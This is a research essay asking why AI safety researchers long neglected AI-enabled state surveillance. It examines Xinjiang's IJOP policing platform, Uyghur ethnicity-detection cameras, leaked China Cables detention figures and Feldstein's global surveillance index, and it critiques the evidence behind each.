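# AI-enabled state surveillance and why AI safety research long paid it little attention

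## What is being compared, and what would count as blindness?

AI-enabled state surveillance is government monitoring that uses machine learning to identify, track, profile or flag people. From about 2017, human-rights groups, investigative researchers and think tanks described such systems in growing detail, especially in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, and in the many countries that bought surveillance equipment from abroad. During the same years, a largely separate group of researchers was writing about the dangers of AI. They were worried about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. They wrote very little about government surveillance in their published research plans. They may have failed to notice it, or noticed it and decided to work on something else. A less obvious possibility is that some of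 them thought surveillance might turn out to be useful.

### The surveillance in question

Face recognition, the most familiar kind, measures the face in a photograph or video frame and searches a database of stored images for a match. *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019), a survey for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shows how uneven the technology was at the time. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the rate at which algorithms failed to find the right picture fell from 4.0 percent in 2014 to 0.2 percent in 2018. Yet an independent report put the error rate of the London Metropolitan Police's system at 81 percent. The software is very accurate under ideal conditions, but poor weather or a fuzzy reference image can sharply reduce its accuracy.

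Platforms that merge records instead combine data that various offices and companies hold separately, attach it to named people, and flag those whose records fit a pattern. The notorious case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), the police data system in Xinjiang. Europe has a much milder version. Under a directive that took effect in 2018, airlines send the records of all their passengers to the police, software searches them for suspicious travellers, and a match can lead to a stop and search. *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, an article on automation in policing, reports that Austria alone had recorded nearly 24 million entries by the time it was written.

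Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. PredPol, an American product that Feldstein describes, learned from two to five years of a city's crime records, took in new events daily, and marked areas as small as 500 by 500 feet on a map for patrols to visit. But if the police have long concentrated on one neighbourhood, the records will over-represent crime there, and so will the forecasts.

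In practice these kinds overlap. Feldstein lists IJOP under predictive policing and treats "safe city" platforms, which connect cameras and sensors to a police command centre, as a separate category. A project that the Chinese company Huawei planned for Belgrade, with 1,000 cameras able to recognise faces and number plates, would fit at least two of his categories. The category matters less than whether a given system contains any machine learning at all. Feldstein concedes that outsiders often cannot tell, because governments and many companies hide what they have.

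Machine learning mostly makes surveillance cheaper. Software can run continuously and do tracking that once needed a large staff, so a government can watch far more people at once. Citizens who cannot know whether a program is reading their posts may start to censor themselves, even if no one has used force against them. Feldstein also points out that a regime that needs fewer human watchers depends less on their loyalty. That bears directly on how long a dictatorship might last, a question that existential risk researchers do care about.

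Phone spyware, wiretaps and taps on undersea cables are older or simpler tools that don't need machine learning. In his taxonomy of digital repression, Feldstein classes them as communications surveillance, separate from AI surveillance. In 2019 he also classed social media monitoring as communications surveillance, but *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2022) names it among the techniques that AI had advanced. The distinction still limits what AI researchers can be criticized for neglecting, because phone-tapping was not part of the subject for someone studying the dangers of AI.

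The definition covers lawful monitoring as well as abuse. Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, which lists the countries that use AI surveillance and their suppliers, also covers both. Many of the countries it lists are liberal democracies.

### The safety field and its neighbours

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety back to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Both argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. For years only a few people shared this concern, but then institutions followed quickly. The timeline in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) dates the Centre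 for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge to 2012 and the Future of Life Institute to May 2014, with a $10 million gift from Elon Musk soon after for research on keeping AI beneficial. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as the landmark, and dates the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group at Berkeley, to August 2016.

By then the safety field, meaning the researchers, funders and organisations mainly concerned with existential risk from advanced AI, had most of the parts it has today. It included independent non-profit institutes, university centres, and teams inside companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI. A handful of donors paid for much of the work outside the companies. Web forums and career advisers had more influence than an outsider might expect, because young researchers turned to them for advice on which problems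 were worth a career.

Many of those donors and advisers came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how a person can do the most good with limited time and money. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls these ideas foundational to the field. The connection has since weakened. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside the movement, complains that people who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety. But in the years that matter here, the field ranked problems much as the movement did.

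AI ethics, a neighbouring field to AI safety, studies harms from systems already in use, such as biased decisions, lack of accountability and surveillance. Its researchers draw on sociology, law and critical theory more than on thought experiments about superintelligence. Roytburg and Miller, who measured how seldom the two groups write papers together, describe a difference between them that is relevant to surveillance. Safety researchers tend to diagnose a failure as a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the social system around the machine and ask whose interests the objective serves.

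"AI safety" also has a wider use. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a "Safety Conception", which includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI systems, from a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field only or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. They argue that many safety researchers would accept the wide definition if asked, but that many speak and act on the narrow one and treat work on topics like privacy and bias as marginal. They think the wide definition is better and that surveillance belongs inside it. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* takes the same view.

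Under the wide definition of AI safety, a field that ignores police cameras is failing at its job, while under the narrow one somebody first has to show that the cameras could contribute to a catastrophe. But an argument about how to define AI safety is not evidence of why particular people left surveillance out in, say, 2018.

Two of the definitions that Harding and Kirk-Giannini count as wide, one from an influential 2016 paper and the other from a Georgetown University think tank, are narrowed by their reference to *unintended* behaviour. A face recognition system that picks out the dissident the police were looking for has done what its operators intended. Surveillance could therefore fall outside "AI safety" either because the harm seemed too small or because the system was working as intended.

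### How the field chose its problems

That second way comes close to the field's central idea, alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or operators intend. This definition applies equally whether a hospital or a secret police force runs the system, although the consequences for everyone else differ greatly. Researchers in AI ethics who use the word usually want it to cover those consequences too.

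A research agenda states which problems a group thinks researchers should work on. The influential 2016 paper just mentioned, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is the standard example. It set out five problems: harmful side effects, "reward hacking" (a system finding a way to score well without doing the task), supervision of systems whose work is hard to check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Such agendas influence what newcomers work on and sometimes what gets funded, so an omission from them is worth explaining.

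Behind the choice of a whole field, as opposed to a technical problem within it, there was often a calculation. Effective altruists rank problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability: how big a problem is, how little effort already goes into it, and how far more effort would help. The career advisers at 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, credit the framework to the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay, spells out the terms, which multiply together:

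good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first bracket is scale, the second is tractability (which 80,000 Hours calls "solvability"), and the third is neglectedness. An extra million dollars is a large percentage increase in spending on a problem that gets almost no money, but a tiny one for global health, which 80,000 Hours estimates gets about $300 billion a year.

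The formula doesn't automatically settle how surveillance should rank. Human-rights groups were already working on it, which made it less neglected. Its scale depends on the time horizon. 80,000 Hours takes a longtermist view, which gives the most weight to effects on future generations, so the estimate depends on whether surveillance could help keep a regime in power for a very long time. The ranking also depends on how the problem is defined. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so "AI tools that could make a dictatorship permanent" might score quite differently from "surveillance" as a whole. Someone using the framework could have ranked surveillance low or fairly high, but would have had a reason for the ranking.

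### What each explanation would leave behind

Blindness means that people left surveillance out because they did not notice it or never seriously considered it. If that is what happened, surveillance should be missing from forum posts, talks, grant write-ups and career advice as well as from the agendas. Some people should also have shown surprise once the facts came out, by writing that they had missed something or by changing their plans.

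The field's social structure could plausibly produce blindness. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study by Ahmed and colleagues to describe close-knit networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation, with a risk of intellectual monoculture. People who mostly read each other's work can all miss the same problem, but they can also all know about it and agree that it is someone else's job, so this structure alone does little to show that the field was blind.

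*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), itself an agenda, remarks that no technical research agenda known to its authors explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. That risk had brought many people into the field, so the absence of surveillance from the same agendas shows little about what their writers had or hadn't noticed. This report therefore has to rely more on the wider literature.

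A choice of scope means leaving out a known problem for stated or recoverable reasons, and there should be a written record of those reasons from the time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* acknowledges that it neglects many non-existential safety and social issues. This is an open choice, but it excludes a whole class of problems at once, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone considered surveillance. A passage that named surveillance and gave reasons for making it a lower priority would be much better evidence. One question-and-answer page for newcomers, *Isn't the real concern AI-enabled surveillance?*, comes close. It grants the danger but replies that preventing misuse is not enough, since well-meaning people could also cause an existential catastrophe with a misaligned system.

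A justification for paying surveillance little attention may be sincere even if it first appears after outsiders complain, but it can't show what people were thinking five years earlier. Outsiders were complaining by 2021, when *AI Development for the Public Interest* observed that AI safety's inquiry into society stayed limited to cases where humanity's survival was at stake. Either a choice or a blind spot could explain that pattern. After the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, an essay in the magazine Noema warned that such talk could distract from mass surveillance, among other things.

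Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that mainstream science passes over and that civil society groups often want done. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, which credits the term to Scott Frickel and collaborators, describes such problems as having escaped attention, but also lists high cost and lack of profit among the reasons they go unstudied. The term therefore covers both problems that researchers overlook and problems they deliberately skip. It describes AI safety's long inattention to state surveillance well enough, but doesn't distinguish between those two explanations.

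Another possible explanation is ambivalence, since some writers may have seen surveillance as both a danger and a safeguard. Bostrom has discussed why governments that fear catastrophically dangerous technologies might have an incentive to set up widespread AI-assisted surveillance. If this attitude was common, there should be writing on both sides, sometimes by the same person, and few outright demands to stop surveillance. Such writing would rule out blindness in the plain sense of never having considered the subject.

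Researchers could still have been blind in some ways even if they had considered state surveillance or deliberately excluded it. A philosopher can weigh the merits of a future worldwide monitoring system without knowing what the police in Xinjiang were installing that year, and a researcher can set aside "misuse by governments" on principle and know equally little. Noticing the idea is separate from noticing the facts, and there may be much better evidence for one than for the other. Someone who defined the field's scope in 2015 may also have had reasons for it, while a student who learned the list of problems from a reading group in 2020 may never have asked what was missing.

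The main period at issue runs from about 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these worries to a wide audience, to 2023, when extinction risk became a subject for governments and newspapers. Detailed reporting on AI surveillance begins only around 2017, and most of the sources behind Feldstein's index date from 2017 to 2019. Nobody can fault a 2015 agenda for ignoring reports that did not yet exist, but such reports were available by 2019.

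## What was known about surveillance in Xinjiang, and when?

Parts of the story were public as early as 2016, though mostly in Chinese. That March, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a government contract for a program that would combine data on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. In August the Xinjiang police began posting procurement notices for their data platform, IJOP, which a CETC subsidiary supplied. In October a Chinese press article described a similar platform in one county of Kashgar Prefecture. A police researcher explained that if someone who usually bought 5 kilos of fertiliser suddenly bought 15, officers would visit to check what it was for.

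In February 2018, Human Rights Watch, a New York-based rights group, published this information in English in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region*. The group had read Chinese police tenders, which AI researchers in California or Oxford could not be expected to do. Its work in 2017 had covered the collection of DNA and voice samples and "Police Cloud", a big-data policing program elsewhere in China. The 2018 report described a system that used such data to pick people out.

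According to the procurement notices, IJOP collected images from cameras, some of which could recognise faces, and data from "wifi sniffers", devices that record the unique identifiers of nearby phones and computers. Security checkpoints sent it number plates and identity card numbers. According to official reports, it also drew on health, banking, family planning and legal records. Officials also visited people at home, some families as often as every day, and entered what they learned about relatives, neighbours and religious practice. One businessman had to state on a form how many times a day he prayed and which mosque he attended.

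IJOP then sent lists of names to the police and local officials, who were supposed to act on them the same day. Two people told Human Rights Watch that they had watched the system produce lists of people for the police to round up. One of them had heard police say that some of those listed would go to "political education" centres, where the authorities held people indefinitely without charge or trial. The evidence on detention was thinner than the evidence on data collection. It came from these witnesses and a few reports by local work teams, and almost nothing was known about how the software chose names. Still, from February 2018 there was public evidence in English that a predictive policing program was helping to fill extralegal detention centres. Human Rights Watch estimated at the time that tens of thousands of people were detained, and within about a year credible estimates had risen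 to as many as one million.

### Taking the police app apart

Officers in Xinjiang use a mobile phone app to communicate with IJOP. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and later that year hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the results in May 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

Cure53 examined the source code of a version of the app dated 20 November 2017 and rebuilt many of its screens, with their forms and drop-down menus. Where a screen would not load, the researchers read the code behind it to find out what officers had to enter. They then showed the screenshots to someone who knew the real app, and he recognised it. The researchers could see what officers had to ask and what kinds of alert officers received. But they had no username or password and never connected to the IJOP servers, so they saw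 no actual person's file and learned little about how the central system generates the alerts.

Officers use the app mainly to enter personal data, report people or things they find suspicious, and carry out "investigative missions" that the central system sends them. The personal data includes blood type, height, political affiliation and the colour of a person's car, all tied to their national identity card number. The menu for recording where an officer is collecting the data includes the option "in political education camps". Another menu lists 36 types of people who deserve special attention.

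Most of what triggered a mission was legal and had nothing to do with religion. Among the triggers that Human Rights Watch found in the code were:

- using an "unusual" amount of electricity
- having a phone, identity card or car that had gone "off-grid", so that the system had lost track of it
- driving a car or using a phone registered to someone else
- leaving one's area of household registration, or staying abroad "too long"
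- being related to someone who had a new phone number, or to someone who had left the country and not come back after 30 days

Officers also had to record whether a person used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks. Some religious acts counted as suspicious too, such as donating to a mosque or preaching the Quran without permission.

The electricity check shows how a mission worked. The system had access to meter readings across the region. When it detected unusual use, it sent an officer the person's details, the dates and the meter reading. The officer went to ask why and chose an answer from a menu: new appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, or no explanation. The officer then decided whether the police should investigate further. The app also scored officials on how well they completed such tasks, which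 gave them a reason to follow up even on alerts they thought were trivial.

The system flagged a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim after police had held him for several weeks for "disturbing social order" and released him. For a week he could move about freely. Then an orange alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to the station and told him to keep away from public places. When he protested that he'd had no trouble the week before, an officer answered that they updated the list every day and agreed that he had better stay at home. On a later trip to a waterpark, he set off another checkpoint alarm and learned that he needed permission to leave his city. He spent the next weeks indoors.

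The app's code indicates what the officers probably saw. A checkpoint can match a person by identity card, face, or phone identifiers, which some checkpoint gates collect without the person's knowledge. The officer's screen then displays an instruction to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest him immediately. The officer also has to check the phone for suspicious content and record the details of anyone travelling with the person. Alim never learned why he was on the list. The anthropologist Darren Byler, who tells what seems to be the same man's story in the magazine Logic, writes that the system had predicted that he was a potential terrorist. That may be so, but a simple watch list of former detainees, updated daily, would have set off the same alarm.

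Others were detained. One woman living abroad said that the police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone while he was visiting Xinjiang. He explained that the app came installed on phones where he lived. The police asked for a receipt, and she sent one. Soon afterwards the authorities took him to a political education camp.

### Cameras that sorted people by ethnicity

In April 2019, a month before the app report, the New York Times revealed that police were using face recognition software to pick out Uyghurs, the largest of Xinjiang's mostly Muslim minorities, in cities far from Xinjiang. This was much easier to recognise as a use of AI than what the app report described. Hong Kong Free Press' *Authorities using facial recognition tech to track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019) relayed the newspaper's findings that the practice had reached wealthy eastern cities such as Hangzhou and Wenzhou,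 and that one city in central China had checked whether residents were Uyghurs 500,000 times in a single month. That figure counts scans and doesn't show how many Uyghurs the cameras found or how often they were wrong. Digital Journal reported that experts had told the newspaper this was the first known case of a government intentionally using AI for racial profiling.

Unlike ordinary face recognition, the ethnicity detection software involved sorts faces into categories without identifying anyone, so it works whether or not the police have a person's picture on file. *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021), an expert report to the Uyghur Tribunal, a body that heard evidence on abuses in Xinjiang, points out that a face recognition product doesn't automatically include ethnicity detection. A company has to deliberately train a separate system on thousands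 of Uyghur faces that people have selected and labelled by hand, which probably takes thousands of hours.

IPVM, the American research and media organisation where Conor Healy works, covers the surveillance industry and had come across the practice well before the Times did. In December 2017 it found a draft standard from China's Ministry of Public Security that called for police face recognition systems to include "Ethnicity recognition: (Uyghur/Non-Uyghur)". The ministry never published that draft, but a similar standard issued the same year called for detection of ethnicity and skin colour without naming any group. An AI researcher could have known about this from the end of 2017, but only by following the security camera trade press.

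IPVM published the most widely reported of its later findings in December 2020, in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*. On Huawei's website, it had found a confidential report, dated January 2018, of a test that ran face recognition software from Megvii, a large Chinese AI company, on Huawei equipment. A "Uyghur alarm" was among the functions that passed. Neither company disputed the document. Huawei said it was only a test with no real-world application, according to The Standard's *Huawei and Megvii tested software to alert police to Uighurs, report says*. Megvii said its technology was not designed to target ethnic groups, according to ID Tech's *Huawei, Megvii Designed Facial Recognition System to Target Uighur Minorities*.

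Huawei's reply is a reason to read Healy's evidence with care, because some of it is much stronger than the rest. Huawei, Megvii and SenseTime, another leading AI company, all applied for patents between 2018 and 2019 that describe sorting faces into Han, Uyghur and other classes. A patent application shows only that a company had an idea and wanted to own it. Product documents are stronger evidence. Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, described software in 2019 that gave police "real-time Uyghur warnings", and its larger rival Hikvision advertised a camera that could identify Uyghurs. Government tenders show that there were buyers. Authorities in Guangxi and Jiangsu, provinces far from Xinjiang, asked for camera systems that could tell whether a passer-by was Uyghur. Together with the scans that the Times reported, the tenders make it hard to maintain that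 the software was only ever tested. IPVM's later *Uniview PRC China Investigation* found that Uniview, another manufacturer, had made Uyghur-tracking software and helped to write the government standards on ethnicity detection.

The accusation that Megvii had supplied face recognition to IJOP did not hold up. The press reported it in May 2019, as in Biometric Update's *Megvii accused of providing facial biometrics for repressive Chinese surveillance system*, because the police app contained code from the company's Face++ product. Human Rights Watch has since confirmed that this code didn't work, and Megvii says it has no relationship to IJOP.

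### One week in June 2017

Until late 2019, the evidence linking the software to the camps came mostly from witnesses and from inferences based on the app. In November, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, a set of leaked classified Chinese government documents from 2017. They included an operations manual for the camps and four short bulletins on the daily use of IJOP. Linguists and other experts examined the documents, and James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, said they matched the official templates in every respect.

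The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) contains a count of what happened to the 24,412 people whom IJOP flagged in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017.

| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Detention not possible for now | 5,508 | 22.6% |
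| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

The shares and the last row are calculated from the bulletin's totals. In the English translation, two of the bulletin's breakdowns by prefecture differ from their totals by 200 and 52 people, probably because of a small copying or translation error. These differences don't change the overall picture.

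Officials checked the names before acting on them. They visited homes and questioned people, and found that some of those flagged had moved away, while others were dead and someone else was using their papers. But the checks seem to have cleared fewer than 2 in 100 people, even if everyone without a stated outcome went free. Two thirds of those flagged were in some form of custody by the end of the week. The Irish Times' *China Cables* says officials judged almost everyone flagged worthy of detention or internment, which is a slight overstatement, since about one in twelve were put under surveillance instead. In a handwritten note on the bulletin, Zhu Hailun, Xinjiang's top security official, still told local party leaders and police chiefs to step up the examinations and report back.

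In December 2020, Human Rights Watch's *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* described another leaked document, a list of detainees from Aksu, one of the same four prefectures. IJOP had apparently flagged the people on it, and officials had then evaluated them and sent them to camps.

China's embassy in London told the Guardian, one of ICIJ's partners, that there were no detention camps and no such documents. The government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said the campaign was a response to terrorism. According to the embassy, thousands of attacks had killed thousands of people in Xinjiang between the 1990s and 2016, and there had been no attacks in the three years since the measures began. The embassy said the centres taught Mandarin, law and job skills, and that trainees could go home regularly. In a March 2019 white paper, the government claimed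 to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014.

The violence was real. Riots in 2009 in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, and from 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities. But the justification doesn't explain the choice of targets. The app did prompt officers to look out for violent videos and the families of suicide bombers, but Human Rights Watch could see no clear link between terrorism and many, perhaps most, of the behaviours the app singled out. The camp manual also contradicts the embassy on the trainees' freedom, as it requires double-locked dormitory doors and a stay of at least a year.

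### How much of it was machine learning?

IJOP itself relied less on AI than many headlines suggested. Human Rights Watch concluded from the app that much of the system worked by simple conditional rules, such as investigating anyone who drove a car registered to someone else. It was unclear whether the central system also ran more advanced analysis on its data, and the group suspected that the authorities had advertised a more sophisticated system than they had.

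The leaked bulletins mostly fit this view. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports that at least 4,122 people had opened and closed an account with the same identity card at least three times since September 2015. *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and then applied for a Chinese visa. An ordinary database search could produce either result. *Bulletin No. 14* is slightly more suggestive of machine learning. It refers to people carrying several "tags", each weighted by how harmful it is, and tells officials to treat people with more or heavier tags more severely. Those weights could have been learned from data or set by a committee.

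Nothing in the bulletins or the app requires IJOP to have replaced human judgment with artificial intelligence, and the bulletins repeatedly order people to go and knock on doors. Some experts described a much more advanced system. Mulvenon told ICIJ that IJOP was a machine-learning platform that did replace human judgment with AI, and called it a "cybernetic brain". He may know things about Chinese military systems that aren't in the documents, and CETC's own engineers said they were adapting military command systems to policing.

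Chris Buckley and Paul Mozur gave further reasons for scepticism in a May 2019 New York Times article, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. A technician who had worked for the Xinjiang authorities told them that surveillance centres needed hundreds of workers to watch the cameras, and that rural police often couldn't operate the equipment. Dust and bad light made the face recognition fail. A study in a journal linked to the Ministry of Public Security found that even the best systems could be accurate in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Adrian Zenz, who has studied Xinjiang's security spending, warned against underestimating how much manpower the high-tech police state still used. Since 2014 the authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor families, and one official complained that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red to keep up with the work IJOP required.

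Machine learning played a part in the surveillance, though mostly a peripheral one. It matched faces at checkpoints and in camera footage, and the ethnicity detectors relied on it entirely. It was used on a large scale, even if its accuracy was poor. Victor Gevers, a Dutch security researcher, found an unprotected company database from which he concluded that some 10,000 checkpoints in Urumqi had made more than six million identifications in 24 hours. Much of the other information came from identity card swipes, meter readings, phone searches and neighbourhood informants, and human officials decided who went to a camp.

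The technology could still do harm even if it was crude. Maya Wang, who led the Human Rights Watch research, called predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression in the South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform arbitrarily targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*. On that view, a crude system works as well as a sophisticated one, because it mainly serves to make arbitrary detention look like the result of analysis. Zenz thinks such a state gets its power from combining technology and manpower, which would give even mediocre software real effects. The two views are compatible, and the June 2017 figures fit both.

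But the distinction could matter a good deal to a technical researcher. Someone who read about IJOP closely in 2019 might reasonably have concluded that it was a police database connected to some cameras, rather than an AI problem. That conclusion would have been much harder to reach about a neural network trained to spot Uyghurs.

### What followed

The first large penalty came in October 2019, before the China Cables, when the United States put SenseTime and seven other Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, an export blacklist, saying they were implicated in abuses in Xinjiang. As The Wire China explains, companies on the list face restrictions on buying American goods, including the chips they depend on. Trade policy played a part from the start. Buckley and Mozur had reported in May that some of President Trump's aides were citing Xinjiang in a push for tougher action against Chinese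 companies during the trade war. Whatever the motive, the decision made Xinjiang business news for the whole AI industry. Several of the companies also sold surveillance systems abroad.

When the Times story came out, Mozur posted a sample of a database of Uyghur faces taken from a scientific paper, as Hong Kong Free Press noted. In September 2019 four researchers asked the publisher Wiley to retract a 2018 paper on algorithms trained to tell Uyghur faces from Korean and Tibetan ones. So by that autumn the surveillance of Uyghurs had come up within machine learning, as a dispute about what researchers should publish. Geneticists faced similar questions, partly because a Yale geneticist had shared DNA samples with a researcher from China's Ministry of Public Security in 2014. According to Human Rights Watch, this collaboration enabled the ministry to identify Uyghurs by their genetic material.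 In 2024 a Wiley genetics journal withdrew a batch of papers from China over doubts about whether the people who gave the samples had properly consented.

Outsiders know much more about the system's first years than about its present state. The bulletins date from June 2017 and the app from that November, and both describe a campaign at its height. Some of the contracts were meant to last far longer. When Healy gave evidence in 2021, Hikvision's face recognition project in Pishan County was due to run until 2040, according to the company's financial disclosures, and Dahua had agreed to build and operate a $686 million network in Yarkant County for nine years. But contracts can end early and software changes, so the rules that flagged people in 2017 are a poor guide to what the police in Xinjiang are using in 2026.

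## How far have AI surveillance systems spread, and how good is the evidence?

Xinjiang was an extreme case, and in 2019 nobody knew quite how many other governments were buying AI surveillance. Feldstein built the AIGS Index to find out. It covers 176 countries, almost every independent state with more than 250,000 people. One full-time researcher and some volunteers went country by country, searching news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public sources, mostly from 2017 to 2019.

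They ranked these sources by reliability, with newspapers like the Wall Street Journal at the top and blog posts at the bottom, and used the weakest ones only when several others agreed. For each country, they recorded only whether there was documented use of each of three kinds of system: smart-city platforms with a direct link to public security, face recognition, and smart policing, which includes crime prediction. Feldstein did not score how heavily a government used its systems, because so little was known that a score would mostly have reflected the researcher's bias. He also didn't judge whether a use was lawful.

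At least 75 of the 176 countries studied were using AI for surveillance. Of these, 64 had face recognition, 56 had smart-city platforms and 52 had smart policing (53 in the body of the paper). Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei supplying at least 50. American companies supplied 32, led by IBM with eleven and Palantir with nine.

The index found AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democencies, 37 percent of closed autocracies, and 41 percent of each of the two groups in between. Feldstein concluded that a country's type of government is a poor guide to whether it buys the technology. Military spending was a better guide, as 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had AI surveillance. He thought the quality of a country's government mattered much more for how the technology was then used, and that autocracies were more likely to abuse it.

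The gap between democracies and autocracies depends on very few countries. The index's table lists 20 of the users as liberal democracies and 10 as closed autocracies, which implies totals of about 39 and 27 countries. If six of those 20 democracies turned out to own only ordinary cameras, the gap would disappear.

### Errors in the index

Some of the evidence concerned ordinary cameras. IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* praised the project's aim but found serious problems in its sourcing. Two case studies from the camera maker Axis, one from China and one from South Korea, dated from 2009 and described simple internet-connected cameras with no AI. The index listed Pelco as a "key company" in the United States partly because an article mentioned its press release about a partnership with IBM. One of the Canadian sources was about detecting leaks in water pipes.

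IPVM also thought the index's total of 75 countries was far too low, because Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its products and was selling them in virtually every country. An American could go online and buy the same model of face recognition camera that Hikvision had deployed in Xinjiang.

Feldstein replied that he was interested in large-scale government use, such as a capital city with 1,000 face recognition cameras linked to a command centre, rather than a police department with a few standalone cameras. This reasonably answers the complaint about Hikvision's sales. He conceded several points on the other complaint. He removed a Canadian source about face recognition in shopping malls and said he had updated the index to take out the Axis material. He explained that the water-pipe article had never counted towards Canada's entry, and he relabelled such items to make this clearer.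 He did not mention any country that had to be removed from the list. The published paper still names Axis for China and Pelco for the United States.

The list of companies was probably the least reliable part. For China it included Axis, which has a negligible presence there, and left out Megvii, which did 95 percent of its business in the country. SenseTime appeared only under Mongolia. IPVM suspected that Huawei and IBM ranked high because they had documented their projects better than their competitors. IBM had already cancelled its video analytics program that spring. The claim that Huawei supplies 50 countries is therefore good evidence that it was active in many places, but weak evidence that it was ahead of Hikvision.

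The comparison between countries has a similar weakness, because China and Denmark each count as one user. IPVM objected that this hides how much more AI surveillance there is in China than in Western democracies. Feldstein deliberately avoided measuring the amount, so his yes-or-no method can't show the difference. The index does support the more modest conclusion that by 2019 dozens of governments of every kind had acquired such systems.

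Feldstein (2022), in *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, raised the count to 97 countries.

| | 2019 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries using AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Smart-city or safe-city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Face recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not counted | 38 |

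Some of the increase must be real, but the new edition also added a category, extended the title to "big data" and drew on three more years of sources. The increase is therefore a poor measure of how fast the technology spread. The new edition also lists "frequently mentioned companies" instead of "key companies", a more accurate label for what the research could find. The index's own web page, Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, was still presenting the 176-country version in early 2026, so it's worth checking which edition a quoted figure comes from.

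A government may also own a surveillance system that doesn't work. Feldstein's 2022 essay describes some disappointing cases. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but crime in the surrounding province stayed flat or rose over the next several years. People he spoke to in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater", meant to intimidate. A Thai technology expert had told him earlier that the smart city in Phuket turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists. In India, by contrast, police routinely used face recognition in sweeps that often targeted poor neighbourhoods with many Muslims and migrants. Feldstein quotes the scholar Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent".

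Despite its faults, the index publicized AI surveillance. The Associated Press, the Wall Street Journal and Al Jazeera all covered it when it came out in September 2019. After that, an AI researcher could learn from mainstream news that AI surveillance was a worldwide business, without reading police tenders or the camera trade press.

### What Citizen Lab found

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, often comes up in discussions of state surveillance, but most of its best-known findings did not involve machine learning. In 2016 it examined suspicious links sent to Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, and traced them to Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus breaks into phones through flaws in their software, and its customers choose whom to attack. The lab's work on internet filtering, such as *Planet Netsweeper*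 (2018), was about governments censoring web pages rather than tracking people.

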